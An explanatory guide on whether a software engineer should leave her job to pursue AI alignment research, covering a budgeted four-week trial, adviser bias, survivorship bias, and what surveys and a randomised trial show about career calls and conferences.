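> For the next six months, I could keep my job and do 8 hours of research a week, or leave and do 35. I'd like to decide by 1 December, when my team plans next year's projects, but I could ask for two more weeks. I have $28,000 in savings, spend $2,500 a month and have no dependants. I'm a citizen here, so I don't need a visa. In four months of evening research I got one result, which failed a better test. I'd leave if I had good evidence that I can do sound research, and stay if teams hire engineers straight from ordinary software jobs. What should I check first, and have I missed an option?

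The adviser can see that her savings would last about 11 months and that her deadline can move a little. She includes the failed result because the adviser would otherwise give advice suited to someone with a better result. The two conditions near the end matter most because they give the adviser a way to change her mind, and she wouldn't need the call if she were going to resign regardless.

Visa rules can rule out an option. Anyone whose right to stay in a country depends on their employer should check the rules with the immigration authority or a lawyer before the advising call. An adviser's account of how another advisee managed may not apply, because that person may have had a different visa.

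### Facts, forecasts and value judgements

Suppose the adviser says, "Leave now. Safety teams take engineers without PhDs, they'll want more people with research experience next year, and nothing else you could work on matters as much." The engineer can agree or disagree with each part separately, and each needs its own test.

| | What the adviser says | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| **Checkable fact** | "Safety teams take engineers without PhDs" | Read five current job advertisements, then ask someone who hires what their last two recruits had done |
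| **Forecast** | "They'll want more people with research experience next year" | Ask how likely this is and what the adviser has seen, then check whether the plan still makes sense if it's wrong |
| **Value judgement** | "Nothing else you could work on matters as much" | Find the assumptions behind it and discuss them with someone who rejects them |

Claims about hiring often sound more factual than they are. 80,000 Hours admits in *Our mistakes* that it should have worked harder to find out how much computer science ability an AI safety researcher needs. In early 2018, some key people in the field told its staff that candidates should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so machine learning PhD programmes. By the end of that year, its career review said top ten, and the staff were still unsure. Some people they had advised in 2017 were still following older recommendations,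 and the staff weren't confident enough in the new ones to suggest that anyone switch. These figures are not a guide to hiring today, but they show why the engineer should ask whether a requirement comes from an employer or is somebody's estimate of what the work demands.

A forecast is easier to test once the adviser has said what it depends on. Before joining 80,000 Hours, Hutchinson advised a woman who worked at a charity to learn more about the sector before founding her own charity, partly because she would have fewer mentors as a founder. The woman founded it anyway, found experienced mentors straight away and did extremely well. The advice was reasonable for someone without mentors, and the woman could find out whether she would have any by asking a few people. The engineer can learn what an adviser's recommendation depends on by asking, "What would have to be different for you to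 advise the opposite?"

Aspiring researchers can check whether their own views are consistent, even though they can't learn from job advertisements which problem matters most. Hutchinson has met people who said they didn't care much about future generations but cared a lot about climate change. When she asked why, they turned out to be worried about people in the future after all.

Learners sometimes skip this step because they assume cleverer people have already done it. In 80,000 Hours' *Alex Lawsen 10 career mistakes*, Lawsen, a former manager of its advisers, says people often suppress their intuitions for this reason. He thinks refusing to listen to anybody may be an even bigger mistake, and he doesn't expect anyone to solve moral philosophy before applying for a job. The engineer could write one paragraph on why she prefers AI safety to her second choice and show it to a friend who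 works on global health. If she can't answer the friend's first objection, she may have adopted her conviction from someone else, and it might not last through six months without pay.

### Eight hours a week or 35

The engineer's message mentions two plans, and the adviser might add a third, the three-day week she had considered earlier. This table assumes she takes home $5,000 a month now, that a three-day week pays 60% of that, and that she spends $2,500 a month in every case.

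| | Keep the job | Three-day week | Leave the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research hours a week** | 8 | 20 | 35 |
| **Research hours over 26 weeks** | 208 | 520 | 910 |
| **Change in savings over six months** | +$15,000 | +$3,000 | −$15,000 |
| **Savings at the end** | $43,000 | $31,000 | $13,000 |

If she leaves, she spends $15,000 of her savings on six months of living costs. She also gives up the $15,000 she would have saved from her salary, so leaving makes her $30,000 poorer than staying. In return she gets 702 extra hours of research, at about $43 an hour. Her remaining savings then cover a little over five months of living costs while she looks for a job.

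Not everyone does this arithmetic. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Hutchinson, was surprised that people with $200,000 in the bank were as cautious as people with nothing. He suggests checking the balance and working out how long it would last. He also thinks some people forget their other safety nets, such as strong qualifications or a family who would help.

Advisers differ in temperament too. Hutchinson tends to favour the safer route and worries about people who take a year out to teach themselves, whereas Wiblin is inclined to tell people to try it because things will work out. The engineer could therefore get opposite advice depending on which of them they spoke to. When a student was afraid of the debt from an American university, Hutchinson gave both sides of the argument because she knew her instinct was to avoid debt. After the call she consulted a colleague and a friend who had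 once turned down a better university for a similar reason, then sent the student a mixture of their views. The engineer can ask an adviser whether their colleagues would give the same advice.

With more hours, she can also do more misguided work before anyone corrects her. If she speaks to a researcher every four weeks, she does 32 hours of work between calls while she keeps her present job and 140 after leaving it. An early mistake like the unbalanced test set could waste most of those 140 hours. So she shouldn't resign until she has someone who will look at her work more than once a month.

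Future employers may also wonder about the gap because, as Hutchinson points out, they can't tell from a CV whether someone was studying or had lost a job because they were terrible to work with. Wiblin suggests doing work that other people can assess quickly. For the engineer, this could be a short public write-up with working code.

Her current employer may also be able to help. Jacob Hilton, a friend of Hutchinson's, was working as a trader when he became interested in AI safety. He asked his employer whether he could learn some of the skills at work, and the firm moved him to a research desk where he could study machine learning. He then won a fellowship at OpenAI, which later hired him. Most software firms have no such desk, but the engineer loses very little by asking.

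### A four-week trial

She can test the choice before she makes it. Eight hours a week for four weeks gives her 32 hours, enough for a small project. Her evening work so far hasn't tested much, because she never decided what would count as failure. Lawsen says people are trying hard enough at a test if they can describe a result that would convince them it isn't working. He says someone who writes a little occasionally and shows it to nobody can go on for two years without learning whether they are any good.

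The engineer could write this down before she starts:

> By the end of week four, I'll have two pages on why switching off the component breaks some plurals, with at least one control that could prove me wrong. The trial succeeds only if I finish the pages, Priya or Tom agrees that my conclusion follows from the data, and I want to carry on.

She doesn't require an exciting result, since she can't control what the model does. A sound experiment that rules out her explanation would pass.

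Lawsen would rather have people set aside a weekend for intensive work than read for an hour or two a week, because hardly anyone knows how much progress to expect from 90 minutes. The engineer can try both. She could work four hours in each of the first three weeks, then take two days' leave next to a weekend and work five hours on each of the four days. The last 20 of those 32 hours would give her some idea of what full-time research feels like. Lawsen warns people not to give up on a sprint because they feel mentally tired after an hour and a half. It's better to finish the four days and then judge them as a whole.

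A trial can also fail because the person did it alone. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Lawsen, notes that somebody may struggle to stay motivated alone but do well with a manager. The engineer would be working alone if she resigned, so the trial is a fair test of that choice, but it's a weaker test of whether she would do well in a research team.

Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that full-time research suits her, and that she would pass the 32-hour trial 75% of the time if it does and 25% of the time if it doesn't. Passing would raise her estimate to 67%, and failing would lower it to 18%. She should decide beforehand whether 67% is enough for her to spend $15,000 of her savings. If it isn't, or if she would resign even at 18%, the trial won't change her decision about resigning, though she could still do the project for enjoyment.

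The trial won't show whether anyone would hire her, but she can test that by applying for jobs while she still has a salary. Lawsen thinks five rejections at the first stage mean little, and that the applicant should ask someone to check the CV and then keep applying. He agrees it may be reasonable to stop for now after about 20 applications for plausible roles without much progress, although the right number depends on the field.

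Denise Melchin stopped applying much sooner. According to *Illustrated summary my mistakes on the path to impact*, she applied for only about seven roles after her degree and a summer internship, all at effective altruism organisations. She started what she calls a real job almost three years after graduating. The first mistake she lists is not applying for more roles. In *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job*, a contractor for 80,000 Hours acknowledges that its material might inadvertently have contributed to frustrations like this, and adds that most people's best options are outside effective altruism organisations.

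### When three advisers agree

Suppose an adviser, a friend from an EAGx and a forum commenter all tell the engineer that she needs a doctorate. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached their views independently. If they did, and each is right 70% of the time, and she had no opinion beforehand, the claim is about 93% likely to be true. If all three read it in the same article, and the article has a 70% chance of being right, the claim is only 70% likely to be true.

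People don't seem to allow for this difference. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion when the agreement behind it came from a single source as when it came from independent sources. The engineer should therefore ask each person "How do you know?" and count the sources instead of the people. A manager who has just hired two engineers counts as one source, but a friend who read the same career review as the adviser doesn't add another.

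People can also misreport advice when they pass it on. In early 2020, 80,000 Hours informally asked several highly engaged members of the effective altruism community what they thought its view of AI was. They overestimated how highly its staff valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, by a factor of two to five. Anyone who tells the engineer what 80,000 Hours thinks could be just as far off, but she can read its current view on its website.

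### Learning from people who succeeded

Researchers often recommend whatever they did themselves. Suppose that 200 engineers leave their jobs to study alignment and 20 become researchers, while 50 others keep their jobs, study part time, and 10 become researchers. One in five of those who stayed succeeded, compared with one in ten of those who left. But two-thirds of the 30 new researchers will say that they left their jobs, and a learner who meets them at a conference may conclude that leaving works better, because the 180 who left and didn't become researchers probably aren't there.

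Collections of advice have the same problem. 80,000 Hours' *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025) gathers career advice from 16 former podcast guests, who were presumably invited because their careers had gone well. The advice may still be good, but to judge it, a learner would also need to know how many people sent similar cold emails and got no reply.

A success story can also end badly after publication. 80,000 Hours presented Sam Bankman-Fried as a positive example of earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) until his company FTX collapsed in November 2022. 80,000 Hours regrets featuring him prominently and has since changed how it vets such stories.

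Even people who get the job they wanted may find that it doesn't suit them. In *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism*, a former research engineer on DeepMind's safety team recalls reading about a talent shortage and expecting to get into the field very easily. The engineer was disillusioned by advice to do a PhD first, but now calls it very reasonable. A master's degree and an internship were enough to get the job, but after two years the engineer found it was a poor fit. That discovery is the most useful part of the account, and someone who asked only how the engineer got in would miss it.

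When the engineer meets a researcher who resigned and did well, she can ask who else started at the same time and what they do now. She may learn more from talking to someone who went back to software after six months than from hearing another success story.

### Advisers with priorities of their own

80,000 Hours wants more people to work on risks from AI, so learners have some reason to suspect that its advisers will steer them in that direction. One contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer* (2020) complained that people in effective altruism came too close to treating only about ten career paths as legitimate and ignoring dozens of others. *The career and the community* (2019) adds that a community makes strong implicit recommendations, which people follow whatever the official advice is. At a conference, people may be polite when the engineer talks about staying in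 software but excited when she talks about resigning, even if no adviser has recommended either.

Hutchinson is open about steering people. When someone wanted to leave a corporate job for sustainability consulting, she would suggest something quite different that she expected to do far more good. One man considering such a move took the kind of job she preferred and told her the advice was the medicine he hadn't wanted but needed. But she also worried that pushing too hard would leave people disillusioned with 80,000 Hours, and she found it very difficult to judge how frank to be.

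The adviser also encourages people a good deal, because many advisees rule themselves out of competitive jobs without applying. Encouragement makes sense for applications, since an unsuccessful one might waste an evening. Resigning would cost the engineer $15,000 of her savings, so "Go for it!" isn't enough to act on, and she should ask whether the adviser means applying or resigning.

Advisers may also face a subtler pressure to recommend a change. 80,000 Hours used to score itself by the career changes it had caused, and it later concluded that it had given itself too much credit. Someone who sensibly stays in their job adds nothing to a score like that. This is a reason to ask an adviser for the best case for staying put, though it doesn't show that the scoring made any adviser's advice worse.

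In the advisers' defence, they state their priorities before anyone applies, and they know about openings that an outsider would miss. Hutchinson suggested DeepMind to someone at a technology company who was thinking of moving within a couple of years, and the person applied immediately and got a job there. She thinks advising helps most when the advisee broadly shares 80,000 Hours' view of which problems are most pressing. The engineer shares that view, so an adviser's enthusiasm for AI safety does little harm when she asks which teams to apply to. It matters much more if she is unsure about working on AI at all. A friend who knows her well may be as useful as an adviser in working out whether she can afford to resign.

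Career advisers can't answer some questions. In a call before 2019, 80,000 Hours was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The advisee published the research to advance their career and later regretted doing so, because it might help lay the groundwork for dangerous technologies. Before publishing a method they worry could be misused, an alignment learner should ask a researcher who studies that kind of misuse, even if an adviser thinks the paper would look good on a CV.

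### Choosing and setting a review date

Lawsen recommends deciding in advance how much information to gather, then choosing an option and sticking to it for a fixed period. He thinks the gathering should rarely take even 20% as long as that period, or about five weeks for a 26-week plan. That is enough time for a four-week trial and a few calls.

If the engineer passes the trial and her manager agrees to a three-day week, she can do 520 hours of research in 26 weeks without touching her savings, and the decision is easier to reverse than a resignation. If she passes but her manager refuses, she has to choose between 8 hours of research a week and 35, and she has already written down what a pass is worth to her. If she fails, she can keep her job and either continue for 8 hours a week or try another kind of work on AI safety.

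Whichever she chooses, she should put the review date in her calendar and treat the plan as a strong default until then. If someone at a conference in week nine urges her to resign, she can say she will consider it at the review in week 26, unless they know of a specific job that will be gone by then.

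## What surveys and controlled studies show

By her review in week 26, the engineer will know what she did after each conversation but not what she would have done without it. Organisations that run advising calls and conferences have the same problem. Most of them ask people afterwards whether the conversation helped, and a few have compared people who took part with people who didn't.

### Ratings after an advising call

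Advisees rated 80,000 Hours calls an average of 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness in 2024, compared with averages between 5.88 and 5.98 in the previous four years. The ratings hardly rose during that time, even though the service went from 31 calls per 100 applications to 14 and might be expected to have picked people it could help more. The organisation's AI adviser has almost the same average, but this doesn't show that a chatbot is as useful as a person, because different people gave the two ratings at different points. The averages may be close only because people give about a six to most free, friendly help.

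On its application page, 80,000 Hours claims that 95% of the thousands of people it has advised would recommend the service to a friend, and that 76% said they had changed their career plans to something with higher impact. It doesn't say how many people answered or how long after the call it asked them. People who enjoyed a call are probably more willing to fill in a form about it, which could inflate both percentages. If 400 of 1,000 advisees replied and 95% of them (380 people) would recommend the service, but only half of the other 600 would, the true figure would be 680 out of 1,000, or 68%.

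The 76% would be hard to interpret even if everyone had replied. People tend to book career advice when they are already thinking about a change, so many would have changed their plans anyway. If 50 out of 100 similar people would change their plans without a call, the call accounts for 26 of the 76 changes, and if 70 would, it accounts for six.

The advisee's idea of "higher impact" can also shift during the call. Someone who arrives wanting to work on global health and leaves persuaded that AI matters more will count a move into AI as an improvement, though they would have called it a loss the day before. Advisees may also report plans that don't work out. An engineer could decide to apply for five fellowships, report the change that evening and then be rejected by all five.

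Some organisations try to estimate the counterfactual effect case by case. Animal Advocacy Careers (2022), a charity that helps people find work improving animals' lives, interviews people who took its online course and then got a job in the field. It measures the results in its own unit, roughly the value of making a top candidate appear out of nowhere and take an average role at an effective animal charity. Someone who would probably have got the job anyway counts for less than one unit. By late 2022 the charity estimated the course's total effect at five units.

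80,000 Hours also finds candidates for employers, and it uses a simpler test for that work. It counts hires where the employer wasn't otherwise considering the person and the person hadn't applied by another route, and it reports 15 of these in the first half of 2025. An employer can check both facts, whereas an advisee can only guess what they would have done without a call. The people hired might still have found equally good jobs elsewhere.

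### Why the EA Survey can't rank conversations

In the 2024 EA Survey, a questionnaire for people involved in effective altruism, respondents chose which influences had done most for their ability to have a positive impact over the past year. A combined 22.9% chose the EA Global and EAGx conferences. In a separate question about where they had made an interesting and valuable new personal connection, 31.6% chose these conferences. Respondents could choose any number of answers, and the percentages exclude anyone who chose none.

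Highly engaged respondents named quite different influences from the rest:

| Named as an influence | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal contact with people in the community** | 60.9% | 17.9% |
| **EA Global** | 23.6% | 2.2% |
| **EAGx** | 19.7% | 4.5% |
| **80,000 Hours website** | 10.8% | 23.6% |
| **80,000 Hours calls** | 6.8% | 2.6% |

Far more people go to conferences than have advising calls. EA Global London drew more people in one weekend in 2025 than 80,000 Hours advised in all of 2024. Since only people who have had a call can name one, the middle column doesn't show that going to EA Global is worth three or four times as much as a call.

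Conferences can look more influential than calls in a survey because more people attend them. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 400 went to a conference and 100 of them named it as an influence, while 50 had a call and 25 of them named that. The conference was named by 10% of all respondents and the call by 2.5%, but half the people who had a call found it influential, compared with a quarter of those who went to a conference. If each attendee had 12 meetings, there was one mention of the conference for every 48 meetings.

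David Moss, who works on the survey, reports that in earlier data the number of respondents who had recently used something had a correlation of 0.8 with the number who named it as an important influence (comment under *How do attendees get value from EA community-building events?*, OllieRodriguez, 2023). He adds that the survey doesn't weight the answers, so a job offer and a pleasant chat each count as one mention.

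The engagement categories are somewhat circular. The survey lists attending EA Global and applying for career coaching as examples of considerable engagement, one of the two levels counted as highly engaged. Some people are therefore in the middle column partly because they went to a conference or sought advice.

80,000 Hours also quotes the same survey's finding that 34% of respondents named it as an influence. That figure combines its website, podcast, job board and calls, so it is poor evidence about the calls alone. Respondents who had joined the community recently named the calls somewhat more often than longer-standing members. This could be because advice is most useful near the start, or because newer members were more likely to have had a call in the past year.

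Among less engaged respondents, 54.5% had made no valuable new connection through any of the listed sources, compared with 12.6% of the highly engaged. An unaffiliated learner may well start in the less engaged group. The survey can't show whether going to a conference would move them into the highly engaged group, because people who make connections easily may also be the ones who go to conferences.

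### What conference attendees report

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) surveyed about 500 people in early 2023, three to eight months after they had attended an EAGx or a smaller event it had funded, which gave them time to see whether new contacts stayed in touch. The main benefits they described were making new connections and learning about career options and the problems that effective altruists work on.

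The survey asked people directly how their new connections had been valuable, so OllieRodriguez expected the answers to overstate connections. But when the analysis grouped similar answers, learning still ranked above connections. OllieRodriguez thinks organisers should probably concentrate on connections anyway, because people can learn much of the same material online, while few other activities let them meet in person. For the same reason, a learner with limited money could spend the conference on meetings and watch any recorded talks at home.

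Attendees of the in-person EAGx events reported an average of 7.8 people they would now feel comfortable asking for a favour, and 3.3 who might speed up their path to having an impact. The averages for the online event, EAGxVirtual, were a little under half as high, at 3.7 and 1.5, but it required no flight or hotel. It is worth considering for learners who can't get travel support and would otherwise give up on conferences.

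A CEA staff member also scored the attendees' written answers. Starting a project on one of the community's priority problems earned 50 points; an internship, job or full-time grant at an aligned organisation earned 20; a change of focus, 10; a future collaborator, 5; and a bit of inspiration, 1. The scorer then reduced the points if attendees thought the same thing might have happened anyway. At each event, the three highest-scoring stories accounted for 20% to 55% of all points. This supports the idea that a few conversations matter far more than the rest, but the scorer acknowledged that a scale running from 1 to 50 makes such a result likely.

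In one of the best stories, an EAGxSingapore attendee believed that without the event they would never have got funding for independent alignment research or had the courage to apply to SERI MATS, an alignment training programme that later accepted them. An attendee who had received very interesting recommendations about their career plans scored zero because nothing tangible had come of them yet.

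The scale has no category for finding out that an experiment is wrong. Priya's half-hour with the engineer saved him or her from building on a false result, but it would probably score zero because it didn't lead to a job, grant or collaborator.

CEA also asks attendees how likely they are to recommend its conferences to "a friend or colleague with similar interests to your own" (quoted in Harling). Someone can answer 9 because the people were kind and the programme was good, even if their own meetings had no useful result.

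A group of Swiss data analysts called SEADS examined the surveys from conferences held between 2018 and 2020. CEA expected likelihood to recommend and overall satisfaction to rise and fall together, but the two were poorly correlated. On average, attendees of EAGx Nordics in 2019 were more likely to recommend their conference than attendees of EA Global San Francisco in 2018 (8.53 versus 8.21 out of 10), but less satisfied with it (3.27 versus 3.98 out of 5).

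At most of the in-person events, community variables, such as feeling welcome and meeting new people, were better predictors of how likely attendees were to recommend the event than the talks or the food were. But the models explained only 13% to 21% of the variation between attendees, and SEADS doesn't claim that meeting more people raises scores. Cheerful people might both meet more people and give higher scores.

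CEA's *10 Years of EA Global* (2025) reports that attendees rate the conference as five to six times more valuable than their best alternative use of the time. This question at least asks people to imagine a counterfactual, but the answers are hard to take literally. If the engineer spent 16 hours at a conference and rated it five times as valuable, she would be claiming that it was worth 80 hours of her best alternative, perhaps research at her desk. One meeting that ended a four-month mistake could be worth that much, but most attendees probably didn't have one. People can also easily underrate an alternative they haven't tried.

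### A randomised trial of advising calls

A randomized trial can estimate what would have happened without a call. If a coin toss decides who gets one, the two groups should be alike on average in ambition, savings and everything else, so any later difference between them is due to either chance or the call. Animal Advocacy Careers ran such a trial and published a summary in 2021. It registered its plans publicly in advance, which makes it harder to measure many outcomes and report only the favorable ones.

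The calls lasted about an hour and resembled those at 80,000 Hours. The charity invited 68 of the 134 applicants and emailed the other 66 to apologise that it couldn't help. Of those invited, 62 had their call. The analysis rightly covered everyone in the invited group who gave valid answers, including people who skipped the call, because dropping them would leave a more motivated group than the comparison group.

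Six months after they applied, both groups answered questions about their attitudes, their career plans, what they had done about their careers, and how much recent changes of plan had altered their expected impact. The invited group scored 1.05 points better on career-related behaviour. This was mostly because about one in ten more of them (roughly seven people in a group of 68) reported each of several things, including a new role they thought would help them help animals and several in-depth conversations about their career.

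The invited group scored 0.48 points higher on expected impact, about the difference that would result if a quarter of them moved up one step, for instance from "no change" to "somewhat higher impact". The charity found no clear effect on attitudes, and the difference in career plans was not statistically significant. The effects were smaller than the charity had predicted, but it still found them impressive if the calls caused them.

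The main reason to doubt that is the missing answers. Many people in both groups never completed the second survey, and more of them were in the group that had been turned away. An invented example shows how this can produce an effect out of nothing:

| | Invited to a call | Turned away |
|---|---|---|
| **People in the group** | 60 | 60 |
| **People who found a new role** | 12 | 12 |
| **People who answered the survey** | 50 | 30 |
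| **New roles among those who answered** | 12 | 4 |
| **Rate the researchers see** | 24% | 13% |

Here the call made no difference, since 12 people in each group found a new role. But those who were turned away and found a job by themselves felt they owed the charity nothing, and most ignored the survey. So the researchers see a gap of 11 percentage points, about the size of the one-in-ten differences in the real trial.

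David Reinstein, who advised on the study, raises this problem in a comment. He recalls that respondents in the two groups differed even in traits they had before the trial, which the calls couldn't have affected. He thinks the charity should have been more tentative, and mentions a method for working out how far missing answers could have distorted a result. Roughly, it removes respondents from the group with the higher response rate until the rates match, once in the way most favourable to the calls and once in the least favourable.

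In the example, this means removing 20 of the 50 invited people. If none of those 20 has a new role, 12 of the remaining 30 do, or 40%. If the 20 include everyone with a new role, none of the remaining 30 has one. The other group's figure is 13%, so the true effect could be anywhere from a gain of 27 percentage points to a loss of 13. Reinstein warns that such ranges tend to be very wide when many people drop out, and this one is too wide to help anyone decide whether to book a call.

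Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. The charity ran further analyses and was somewhat reassured. It also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied and found the results promising. This check can include people who didn't answer the survey, because they may still have a public profile. But deciding whether one job is better for animals than another takes judgement, and Reinstein would like an outside rater to do it without knowing who had received a call.

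The trial is some evidence that an hour of career advice can prompt people to act within six months, but the effect could also be zero. Even then, a learner would lose only an hour or two, so the trial is no reason to turn down a free call, but a donor deciding whether to pay for 1,000 calls needs better evidence.

The evidence from advising calls in animal advocacy applies only partly to alignment. The calls were similar in form, and most advisees in both fields wanted to do good and didn't know which job to aim for. But animal charities need fundraisers, campaigners and managers, so an adviser can often point a capable person to a role they could do next month. Running experiments on language models for an alignment team requires skills that take months or years to build. A call could still change what the learner studies, but six months may be too soon for that to lead to a new job.

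Animal Advocacy Careers chose among its applicants at random, while 80,000 Hours picks the minority it thinks it can help most. If 80,000 Hours picks well, its calls might have larger effects, but they might have smaller ones because it prefers people who are already well informed and likely to succeed, some of whom would have found the same job without help. Animal Advocacy Careers guessed that a call helps most when someone is already trying to help animals but doesn't yet know much about effective altruism.

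The people it turned away could look for help elsewhere, so the trial compared a call with whatever else people found. An alignment learner who can't get a call today can use an AI adviser or choose from a directory of free advisers. Missing out on a call probably matters less to them than it did to someone in 2021.

Over the same period, the charity ran a separate trial of an online course, with 321 applicants. It guessed that a call helped each person slightly more, but that the course was better value because extra participants cost it almost nothing. A call takes the learner about one hour, and the course about ten. The comparison is rough because the charity did not randomly assign applicants to the two services, and those who asked for calls already knew more about effective altruism.

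Animal Advocacy Careers has since reported filling 105 roles in its first five years. This total covers all its programmes, and there was no control group, so it doesn't show how much the calls contributed.

### Before and after EAGxAustralia

Two members of the organising committee of EAGxAustralia 2023 evaluated the conference by surveying attendees shortly before the event in Melbourne and again about six months later, rather than by asking whether they had liked it. For comparison, they also surveyed people who didn't attend, mostly from the mailing list. Both surveys were completed by 38 attendees, about 14% of everyone at the conference, and 40 non-attendees.

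The 20 numerical measures included how many community events each person had attended, how many people they knew well enough to ask for a favour, how much they donated, how important they found various problems, and when they had last applied for a grant or a job in effective altruism. The organisers compared changes among attendees with changes among non-attendees. This design accounts for events that affect everyone, such as a recession, provided that both groups would have changed in parallel without the conference.

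The researchers found no effect they considered credible. Attendees gave A$43 more than before, while the comparison group gave A$1,263 less. But the first survey covered the end of the Australian tax year in June, when many people make their annual donation, and the second didn't. The comparison group also probably contained more professionals with money to give. Without the three donors most affected by the timing, the difference fell from A$1,306 to A$341 and was no longer significant. Both groups barely changed on all other measures.

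One objection is that the study was too small. A reader calculated that it had about a 23% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 points on its rating scales. A difference of that size isn't trivial, since it would take a fifth of attendees moving up one level to produce it, for example from last having volunteered months ago to having done so this month. A study would need around 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

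The organisers replied that the questions must work, since their survey had picked up large differences between the two groups at the start. The reader had already pointed out that detecting those differences is easier than detecting the effect of a conference. Attendees began with an average of 12.9 friends in the community, compared with 4.9 for the others, and nobody expects one weekend to produce a gap that large. The organisers say they can rule out effects larger than about 20% on most measures, which is useful for assessing claims that a conference transforms its typical attendee.

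Those starting differences led to a second objection, that the groups were too different to compare. The organisers answered that the groups can start at different levels as long as they would have changed at the same rate without the conference. Their method would have hidden a large effect only if attendees would otherwise have lost interest and the conference had cancelled out that loss. One of the authors thought this was plausible, because people may tend to sign up for a conference when their enthusiasm is at its peak and then drift back to normal. He called this the biggest weakness of the analysis.

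Another commenter argued that the survey's design couldn't detect much effect on people who attend every year. If each conference only maintains their involvement, they give the same answers before and after, even though they would drift away without the conferences. The author thought the effect should still be strongest in the first few months and fade before the next event, and that the survey might have caught this fading. The commenter doubted that it would show up over six months. First-time attendees would be a better test, but there were too few of them.

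Some attendees could not score any higher on the scales. A person who already volunteers, donates and goes to every local event can't become much more involved, but can still switch to more useful work. One commenter had given away half their income and run a local group for years before moving to a career in biosecurity, which they considered much more valuable. They were involved both before and after the move, so a survey like this one would have recorded little change.

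The most important objection for one-on-ones is that a few people may get nearly all the benefit. If one attendee in ten had a meeting that changed their career, the 38 respondents would include about four such people, too few to shift an average noticeably. CEA's events team thinks most of the value comes from these rare cases and didn't expect the study to change its plans, but it accepted the result as evidence against its looser claim that conferences change people's attitudes and habits.

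The organisers had raised this possibility themselves, but they didn't want it to distract from their finding that most attendees showed no measurable change. Both sides can be right. The engineer should expect that a conference probably won't change her career or habits much, and go if she thinks a small chance of one excellent meeting is worth $1,150.

A randomised trial would settle more of this. The organisers suggested randomly admitting half of about 60 borderline applicants. With 30 people in each group, that trial would be even less likely to detect a small effect than the study they had just done, and one commenter noted that borderline applicants may not resemble the people who gain most. Randomly rejecting strong applicants would be more informative, but it would hurt those applicants and might exclude a speaker.

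The organisers liked the cheaper option of following people who were admitted but couldn't attend. One conference has too few of them, but CEA could combine several conferences. People who cancel because they can't afford the trip would be a better comparison group than a mailing list, although having less money could also affect their careers.

### Whether anyone's research improved

These studies measured very different outcomes, and most are some distance from alignment research:

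| | Outcomes measured | Compared with | Closest outcome to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80,000 Hours ratings** | Usefulness, willingness to recommend, changed plans | Nothing | A plan to do research |
| **EA Survey 2024** | Influences and sources of connections | Nothing | None |
| **CEA's attendee survey** | Connections, learning, jobs, grants, projects | Attendees' own guesses | A grant to do research |
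| **Animal Advocacy Careers trial** | Attitudes, plans, actions, expected impact | Applicants turned away at random | A new role |
| **EAGxAustralia 2023** | Involvement, donations, priorities, applications | People who didn't attend | An application for a job or grant |

None of the five studies had anyone read a participant's research before and after a conversation, so they provide no evidence on the engineer's first question, whether her experiment supports her claim. Even a perfect trial of career calls wouldn't show whether office hours improve experiments.

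In February 2026, a CEA staff member wrote in a discussion of the organization's growth that they had joined the month before to build an internal evaluation function, with career changes and donations as a top priority. They were still learning the job and hoped to have some defensible ideas soon.

Testing research feedback would be easier in one respect, because a draft can show improvement within weeks. An organisation could collect drafts from 200 learners, give a random half of them a conversation with a specialist this month, and promise the rest the same conversation in three months. After two months, everyone would submit a new draft, and reviewers who didn't know which learners had talked to a specialist would judge whether each conclusion followed from the data. Several reviewers would have to read each draft, since experts often disagree about how much a flaw matters. Everyone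 would eventually get a conversation, so learners who were still waiting would have a reason to stay in the study.

The engineer can't toss a coin for her own career, but she can write down her counterfactual before she knows what the other person will say. The evening before she talked to Priya, the note could have been:

> If Priya cancels, I'll spend the next two weeks repeating this on a larger model. I'm 80% sure my test set is fine.

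After the call, she could compare the note with what she did. She had been wrong about the test set, and she spent the two weeks on a balanced one instead. Without the note, she might have said in a survey six months later that she had been about to check the test set anyway, or that Priya had saved her a year. The note can't prove what the call was worth, because she might still have found the mistake herself on the third day with the larger model, but it does keep her from misremembering what she believed before the call.
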